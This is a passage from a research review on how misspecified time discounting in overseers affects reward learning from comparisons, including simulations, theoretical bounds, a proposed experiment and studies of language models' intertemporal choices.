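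A roughly correct model of a person's short-sightedness was often enough to avoid most of the harm to reward learning. Chan and colleagues simulated short-sightedness as either a low δ or a cut-off after which the person ignores all rewards. These are different discount functions, since a cut-off gives weight 1 up to some delay and 0 afterwards. A learner that assumed either one when the other was true still did better than one that assumed only random errors. This is direct evidence that assuming the wrong discount family can be better than assuming none, although the learners used demonstrations rather than comparisons.

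They also simulated hyperbolic discounting, but their formula discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones, which the hyperbolic function does not. Each step of delay reduces a value V to V/(1 + kV). This adds k to 1/V, so a reward R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + kRt). With k = 0.1, a reward of 1 keeps 91% of its value after one step, while a reward of 10 keeps only 50%. People do the opposite and discount small amounts more steeply.

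This simulated person also never reverses a preference between two single rewards as they get closer in time, because adding the same amount to both values of 1/V leaves their order unchanged. Schultheis and colleagues note that methods of this kind can't solve for a given discount function or infer one from data. Chan and colleagues' results for this simulated person therefore provide little evidence about true hyperbolic discounting.

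When the learner knows the bias, short-sighted behaviour can reveal more about the reward than far-sighted behaviour. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a driver planned and told the learner the correct number. The driver wanted to change lanes, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner's log loss was 1.38, no better than guessing. The log loss was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, because they went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed.

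### Comparisons by short-sighted overseers

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing reward learning from comparisons when the learner assumes the wrong discount function. A simulated overseer compares two paths across a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, and the learner infers a reward for each of the four colours. The overseer discounts exponentially, but the learner assumes no discounting. Besides the rewards, the learner can adjust only a rationality coefficient, which multiplies every difference in value in the Bradley–Terry model, so a lower coefficient means noisier choices.

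The learner first estimates this coefficient from 20 answers about known rewards and then infers an unknown reward from five comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues measure regret, which is 0 if a policy trained on the inferred reward is optimal and 1 if it is no better than random. Estimating the coefficient rather than fixing it at 1 substantially reduced regret, but only for a limited range of δ. Outside that range, even a learner given the overseer's δ did badly with five comparisons.

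Adjusting for noise can partly compensate for discounting because discounting shrinks differences in value. If path A gives 1 more reward than path B at each of ten steps, the learner computes a difference of 10, while an overseer with δ = 0.5 values the difference at about 2. A coefficient of 0.2 scales the learner's difference down to 2, so its prediction roughly matches the overseer's choices. But if A gives a reward of 3 immediately and B gives 5 three steps later, the overseer values B at about 0.6 and prefers A. With any positive coefficient, the learner still predicts that the overseer will probably choose B, and lowering the coefficient only moves the predicted probability closer to one half.

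Ghosal and colleagues prove that overestimating the coefficient makes a learner overconfident in mistaken choices, and recommend a low value when in doubt. A low value limits the damage from a wrong discount function but doesn't remove it. In their tests with demonstrations, a person with δ = 0.1 behaved almost exactly as the model predicted, but did so for many different rewards, so the close fit didn't show which reward was right.

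They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions. The comparisons were close to optimal, and fitting the coefficient made little difference to them. The participants may have had little reason to discount, because the paths were so short and the experimenters had made up the rewards.

### When a small error in the model stays small

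Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate model of the person always leads to a more accurate inferred reward. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. Their first theorem shows that it does not. For any continuous-action task, assumed model and finite dataset, there is a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

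The proof constructs this person to fit the data. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person's reward favours numbers near 0. But the person chooses actions in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times as often as the model predicts. If the interval has a width of 10⁻¹², the person still acts within it less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost right. The learner, however, observes only the single action 1 and wrongly infers a reward that favours numbers near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the particular dataset and the data have to be unrepresentative of what the person usually does.

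Their second theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. A single set of reward parameters must fit the data best under the true model of the person, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in those parameters. If K is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits, then

(error in the reward parameters)² ≤ 2K/c,

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens away from its best point. The bound is linear in K for the squared error, so halving the error itself requires cutting K to a quarter.

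The published proof has a gap because it treats an average over actions chosen under the true reward as if the person had chosen them under the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The learner picks the parameters that fit best, and the true parameters fit worse by at most K. If the true parameters are a distance d from the learner's, they fit worse by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 can't exceed K. This argument needs concavity only in the assumed model, and designers can check that without knowing how the person really decides.

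Hong and colleagues also show that if a person discounts exponentially but with a different δ from the model's, K is at most proportional to the difference between the two values of δ. The constant of proportionality is large, so with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit on K is 500. If the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, the squared error can't exceed 9, so the bound is informative only if c is above 111.

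In their simulations, by contrast, reward error rose less than proportionally with K. The simulations used three 8 × 4 grids in which a person can stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a reward of 3, which the learner doesn't know. Moves go astray 30% of the time. The researchers lowered the person's δ while the learner continued to assume δ = 0.98.

A simplified version without lava or stray moves shows the direction of the error. Suppose the waypoint is two steps away, the goal is ten steps away, and each gives its reward at every step after arrival. If the waypoint's reward is 1, a person prefers the goal when its reward is above 1/δ⁸, which is 1.18 at δ = 0.98 and 6.0 at δ = 0.8. Someone with δ = 0.8 and a goal reward of 3 therefore stops at the waypoint, and a learner that assumes δ = 0.98 infers that the goal's reward is less than 1.18.

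Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the learned reward fell as they moved the learner's model of the players from near-optimal play towards the players' actual behaviour. The players' main weakness was failing to allow for gravity, so the result supports the general claim that better models of people improve reward learning, but it doesn't test discounting.

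### Why the bound and the negative theorems differ

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in δ can leave the learned reward far from the true one. Their result differs from Hong and colleagues' bound mainly because of c. Suppose a learner assumes δ = 0.98 for the earlier agent, whose true δ is 0.99 and who can stop for 0 or continue for a now and b one step later. If the learner knows that b = 10 and has to estimate only a, its estimate is off by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If continuing is worth 1 to the agent and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, K is about 0.001 and c about 0.2, so Hong and colleagues' bound on the error is just over 0.1.

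If b is also unknown, potential shaping can change a and b together without changing any prediction, so c = 0 and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this ambiguity by assuming the best reward is unique, and their grids have only one unknown number.

The two sets of results also measure different things. Skalse and Abate compare how two reward functions rank policies, while Hong and colleagues compare parameters. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound a trained policy's performance because some environments amplify small reward errors. For example, an error of 0.1 is enough to reverse a choice between two options that differ by 0.05.

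Strong concavity can fail even when only one parameter is unknown. In a 3 × 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Comparisons avoid this problem if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the overseer judges finished trajectories and doesn't plan. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is then concave in the weights for any fixed discount function, even a wrong one. But the strong concavity constant c can be tiny if the horizon is long.

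For example, an overseer with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) chooses between no benefit and a benefit worth 11 after ten steps, which has a discounted value of 1. A learner that assumes δ = 0.5 discounts the next step correctly, but it has to give the delayed benefit a reward of 1,024 to explain the overseer's choices. The error is 1,013, which is within the bound of about 1,076. For a benefit t steps away, the learner overstates the reward by a factor of 2^t/(1 + t), which is 2 for three steps, 93 for ten and about 50,000 for twenty.

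If the comparisons instead show the benefit at two delays, half at one step and half at ten, the learner's estimate with unlimited data is about 11.2, close to the truth. The wrong discount function then distorts the learner's predictions rather than its estimate. The learner expects the overseer to choose the benefit ten steps away 50% of the time, but the true figure is 73%.

### An experiment that varies comparisons and horizon

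None of these experiments plots reward error against both the number of comparisons and the horizon while the learner assumes the wrong discount family. Ghosal and colleagues use five comparisons throughout, and their overseer always discounts exponentially. Hong and colleagues' grid experiments use the person's exact behaviour, which is equivalent to unlimited data. Chan and colleagues vary the length of demonstrations from 3 to 30 steps but don't study comparisons.

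The missing experiment could start with simulated overseers who discount exponentially, hyperbolically or quasi-hyperbolically, and whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. They would compare trajectories of 10, 30, 100 and 365 steps, and the reward would be a weighted sum of ten features. For each overseer, five learners would fit the reward to between 100 and 100,000 comparisons. Three would each assume a different one of these discounting families, one would assume a fixed δ, and one would leave discounting unrestricted. Longer trajectories usually differ more in total value, which makes choices less noisy, so the experimenters would have to rescale the rewards to keep the average error rate the same at every horizon.

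Each learner needs at least two scores: its error rate on new comparisons, and the true value lost by a policy trained on its reward. If overseers reverse their preferences, the experimenters would have to decide in advance which valuation counts as true, such as the overseer's at the start. They should also run every condition twice, once with each feature always at the same delay and once with varied delays. With fixed delays, a learner that assumes the wrong discount function may have an error rate near zero and still lose more value as the horizon grows. With varied delays, both scores should level off at an error that more comparisons can't remove. The theory doesn't determine how high that level would be for ordinary trajectories, or how quickly it would rise with the horizon.

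A version of the experiment with people could assign them reward functions, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but people may not discount assigned points the way they discount events they care about. Their discounting may also change during the experiment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Evans and colleagues and several later groups assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) considers people whose foresight depends on their situation. Simulating overseers whose discount function drifts between comparisons would show how much such changes matter.

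## What reward models in use assume about time

The standard formulation of reward learning discounts the rewards in a trajectory, but designers often omit discounting when they fit a reward to an overseer's comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all recent work assumed people judge a trajectory segment only by the sum of its rewards.

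### Short clips and hand-set discount factors

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) follow this pattern in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They trained a small quadrotor to fly loops using 1,000 comparisons of 1.25-second clips. Their reward model scores each time step and predicts preferences from each clip's total score, with every step counting equally. They then trained the policy with a discount factor of 0.995 per step, and used 0.99 for a simulated walking robot.

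The real drone receives 50 commands a second. If a step in training lasts equally long, a clip has about 62 steps. An event at the end of the clip has full weight when clips are compared, but when the policy is trained, its weight from the start of the clip is only 0.995⁶² = 73%. An event five seconds away has a weight of 29%. Knox and colleagues note that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms need discount factors below the task's true one, so the factors used in training needn't reflect anyone's patience.

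Clips this short also reveal little about how the overseer discounts. Suppose an overseer with δ = 0.995 compares two clips with the same good event, worth 1, which comes at the start of one and the end of the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the overseer picks the clip with the earlier event 57% of the time. It would take about 220 answers to this question to distinguish this overseer from someone who doesn't discount.

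In Merk and colleagues' study, the person who had written a reward function by hand for the loops also compared pairs of clips, and their choices matched that function only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which people judge over a whole manoeuvre. If they are right, no discount function would solve the problem, because a weighted sum of separate steps is the wrong model whatever the weights.

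Other researchers leave out discounting altogether. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set the discount factor to 1 for the whole task. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### When the assumed discounting is wrong

Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when designers use the overseer's discount factor both to fit the reward and to train the policy. With a different factor, the learner will still look for a reward that explains the answers, but it may be unable to recover the policies the overseer would consider best.

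Designers can't observe the overseer's discount factor, and people don't generally discount exponentially. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of fixing any factor below 1 in advance, except for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work. For everyone else, they suggest interpreting comparisons with a hyperbolic function, approximated by a mixture of exponential functions. A factor of 1 is also an assumption, and in the earlier study-programme example it made the learner undervalue an exam result that came ten weeks later.

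Knox and colleagues call their advice speculative because the field lacked a rigorous treatment of discounting in reward learning from preferences. Skalse and Abate's theorems and Ghosal and colleagues' simulations each fill part of this gap, but neither shows how many comparisons a learner needs, or how wrong the learned reward will be, when overseers don't discount exponentially.

### What happens after the clip ends

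People may also consider events that a clip doesn't show. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

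Knox and colleagues therefore propose a model based on regret. The regret of an action is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the best plan that starts with that action. In this model, the overseer tends to prefer the segment with less total regret. In a delivery game, the model predicted people's comparisons better than one based on the sum of rewards.

Under the regret model, the discount factor δ affects even comparisons of single steps. Suppose a system can take a reward of 2 now, which ends the task, or wait one step for a reward of 3. Taking the 2 is always better if only the first step's reward counts, but under the regret model waiting is better if δ is above 2/3. With δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7, so taking the 2 has a regret of 0.7.

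Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine which policies are optimal, even if the learner doesn't know δ. They don't always determine δ itself. For example, a later reward of 5.4 with δ = 0.5 produces the same regrets as a reward of 3 with δ = 0.9. In both cases the system should wait one step for the later reward, but if the wait increased to two steps, it should wait only in the second case. The proof also assumes that overseers discount exponentially and recognise the best course of action.

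If overseers do consider what comes next, the earlier method for recovering discount weights in the gym example fails. They would value "exercise" at −1 instead of −16, the same as "exercise, enjoy the benefits", and the learner would assign the benefits a value of zero.

Sums of rewards also can't show whether each passing step should add or subtract reward. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally and leaves the comparison the same. But the constant can change the best behavior. A delivery vehicle that loses 1 at every step should reach its destination quickly, while one that gains 1 at every step should never arrive. Knox and colleagues found that learners that summed rewards performed catastrophically in such tasks unless the researchers added a correction.

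### Reward models for language

A reward model for a language model typically scores a whole response at once. If the prompt is treated as the state and the response as a single action, the trajectory segment has only one step. Its return is r(0), because δ⁰ = 1. As Knox and colleagues point out, every discount factor therefore predicts the same comparisons.

Even if the designers added a discount factor, it would apply to later turns of the conversation, not to the events that a response describes. Suppose a user asks whether to take $500 now or $550 in a year, and the overseer prefers the response that recommends waiting. Training raises that response's score, but the overseer may have liked its advice, its tone or its clearer explanation. The reward model has no function D(t) that the designers could inspect or replace, because anything it learns about waiting is stored in the same weights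 as what it learns about grammar, facts and style.

The logarithmic bound doesn't describe how a language reward model learns, because the bound assumes that the learner knows the payoffs and the discounting formula, and the model receives only text. The bound could apply if the designers extracted the amounts and dates from the responses, fitted a discount function to them separately, and kept the rest of each response the same.

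Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small chat model with 36 layers. Several methods pointed to the upper half of the network. They could also change the model's preference by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which at one layer multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. But the same region also carried unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was. Finding such a region lets a designer influence the model's choices, but it doesn't provide a discount function.

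### How language models choose between payments

Researchers have also given language models the kinds of questions that economists ask people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. For each question, there is one value of k at which a hyperbolic chooser is indifferent between the two options. For $31 now or $85 in a week, that value is (85/31 − 1)/7 = 0.25 per day.

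They then varied the later payment in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where each model's choice switched. They repeated both tests after telling the models to answer as a person with heroin dependence. The table shows the results when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Who answered | k from the questionnaire | Mean k from the search | Median k from the search | Questions with a switching point |
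|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin role | 0.0041 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin role | 0.0025 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 9 of 27 |
| People without heroin dependence | 0.013 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| People with heroin dependence | 0.025 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

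The models seem several times more patient than people on the questionnaire, but not in the search. The search gives a mean k above the human figure of 0.013 in every condition, including four additional ones in which the models reasoned first. These averages leave out the questions without a switching point. In one of those questions, Qwen3-4B reasoned first and then chose $31 now over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7.

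A model's apparent patience can also depend on irrelevant details. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts, the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, so only the smaller payment made sense. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger one about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Stronger models can therefore respect a deadline, but this test doesn't measure how steeply they discount.

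Not all models become more patient when told to. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between a payment in one week, which fell from 20 to 13 cents over the list, and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait, and the researchers converted that answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

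They repeated the test after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. A fully responsive model would change its discount factor by 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Some models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer in every trial. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

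This test can't identify a model's discount function, because all the questions use the same two delays. As with the five-question test for people, an exponential and a hyperbolic function can fit the answers equally well but discount longer delays very differently. The test can't detect quasi-hyperbolic present bias either, since β cancels when both payments are delayed. Each model gives only one switching point, so it can't answer inconsistently.

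Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the amounts and the delays, using Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The later payments ranged from $7 to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. For each model, they fitted the probability of waiting as

1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))),

where d is the number of days between the payments and r is the extra money as a share of the sooner payment. A model that discounts should require a larger r when d is larger.

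Most of the models didn't show this pattern. With reasoning turned on, the extra money needed for Qwen3-4B to choose the later payment even fell as the wait grew longer. No decreasing discount function allows that when the sooner payment is immediate, so unrestricted discounting can't fit those choices either. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but its fitted curves changed when the researchers turned its reasoning off. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B also made a choice that no decreasing discount function allows. In the heroin role, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 now, and its stated reason was that waiting might help with impulse control.

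Tak and colleagues' formula is not itself a discount function. If b₀ = 0, it predicts indifference when r = kd, with k = −b₁/b₂, which is exactly the hyperbolic condition when the sooner payment is immediate. But the only time the formula uses is the time between the payments, so it predicts the same choice when both are delayed equally. It therefore can't represent the preference reversals that distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting.

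All three studies test a model's own choices, or its choices in an assigned role, which are weak evidence of how well a reward model has inferred an overseer's time preference. A model that chooses erratically for itself may still predict an overseer well, and a model may choose patiently but mispredict an impatient overseer. It also isn't always clear whose preference the answers express. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model about its choice, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had relied on a model of common human decision-making.

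A more direct test would measure overseers' indifference points, train a reward model on the same overseers' comparisons of responses, and then have the model score pairs of responses that differ only in whether they recommend waiting. If the model had learned the overseers' discounting, the response it scored higher would switch at the same amounts as the overseers' own choices.

### Training overseers to fit the model

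Designers can also try to change the overseer's answers to fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a delivery game whose scoring they first taught to the participants. They tried to make people compare routes either by the sum of rewards or by regret, in three ways:

- They displayed the sum or the regret of each route.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and to base their answers on it. Some people then used the rule in a new game with different scoring.
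- They changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making.

The table's last column shows whether rewards learned from these answers led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from a control group's answers.

| Method | Target | People (treated, control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Were the learned rewards better? |
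|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Sum | 39, 42 | Yes, significant at 1% | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes, significant at 1% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Sum | 10, 10 | Yes, significant at 1% | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes, significant at 1% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Sum | 10, 10 | Yes, significant at 1% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear change | Yes |
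| New question | Sum | 9, 9 | Yes, significant at 5% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Significance levels don't measure effect size, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of changing the question as relatively small. They also conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but training people to use sums in the same game made those rewards worse. They attribute the worse rewards to the limits on what sums can identify. People can follow the assumed model closely and still give answers that don't determine the best policy.

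None of these experiments tried to change how people discount. Designers could teach overseers to discount exponentially at δ = 0.9, and the overseers' discount functions would then belong to a family the learner can handle. But the learner would recover only the 0.9 the designers chose, not how the overseers themselves value the future.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods leave a person's reward function unchanged and affect only how the person turns it into answers. That distinction is clear in a game with assigned scores but less clear for discounting, because how much someone cares about later events is part of what they want. Even in the game, people didn't fully accept every rule. Those trained in the same game rated the regret rule 6.3 on average and the sum rule 4.2, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

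Whether such training would distort time preferences depends on why people discount as they do. If overseers give hyperbolic answers because delayed payoffs are hard to evaluate, showing them each option's present value could correct a mistake. If they care more about the present, the same display could hide that preference from the learner. Enke and colleagues found signs of both, so designers who try this should ask overseers whether they agree with the rule, and compare their answers with and without it.
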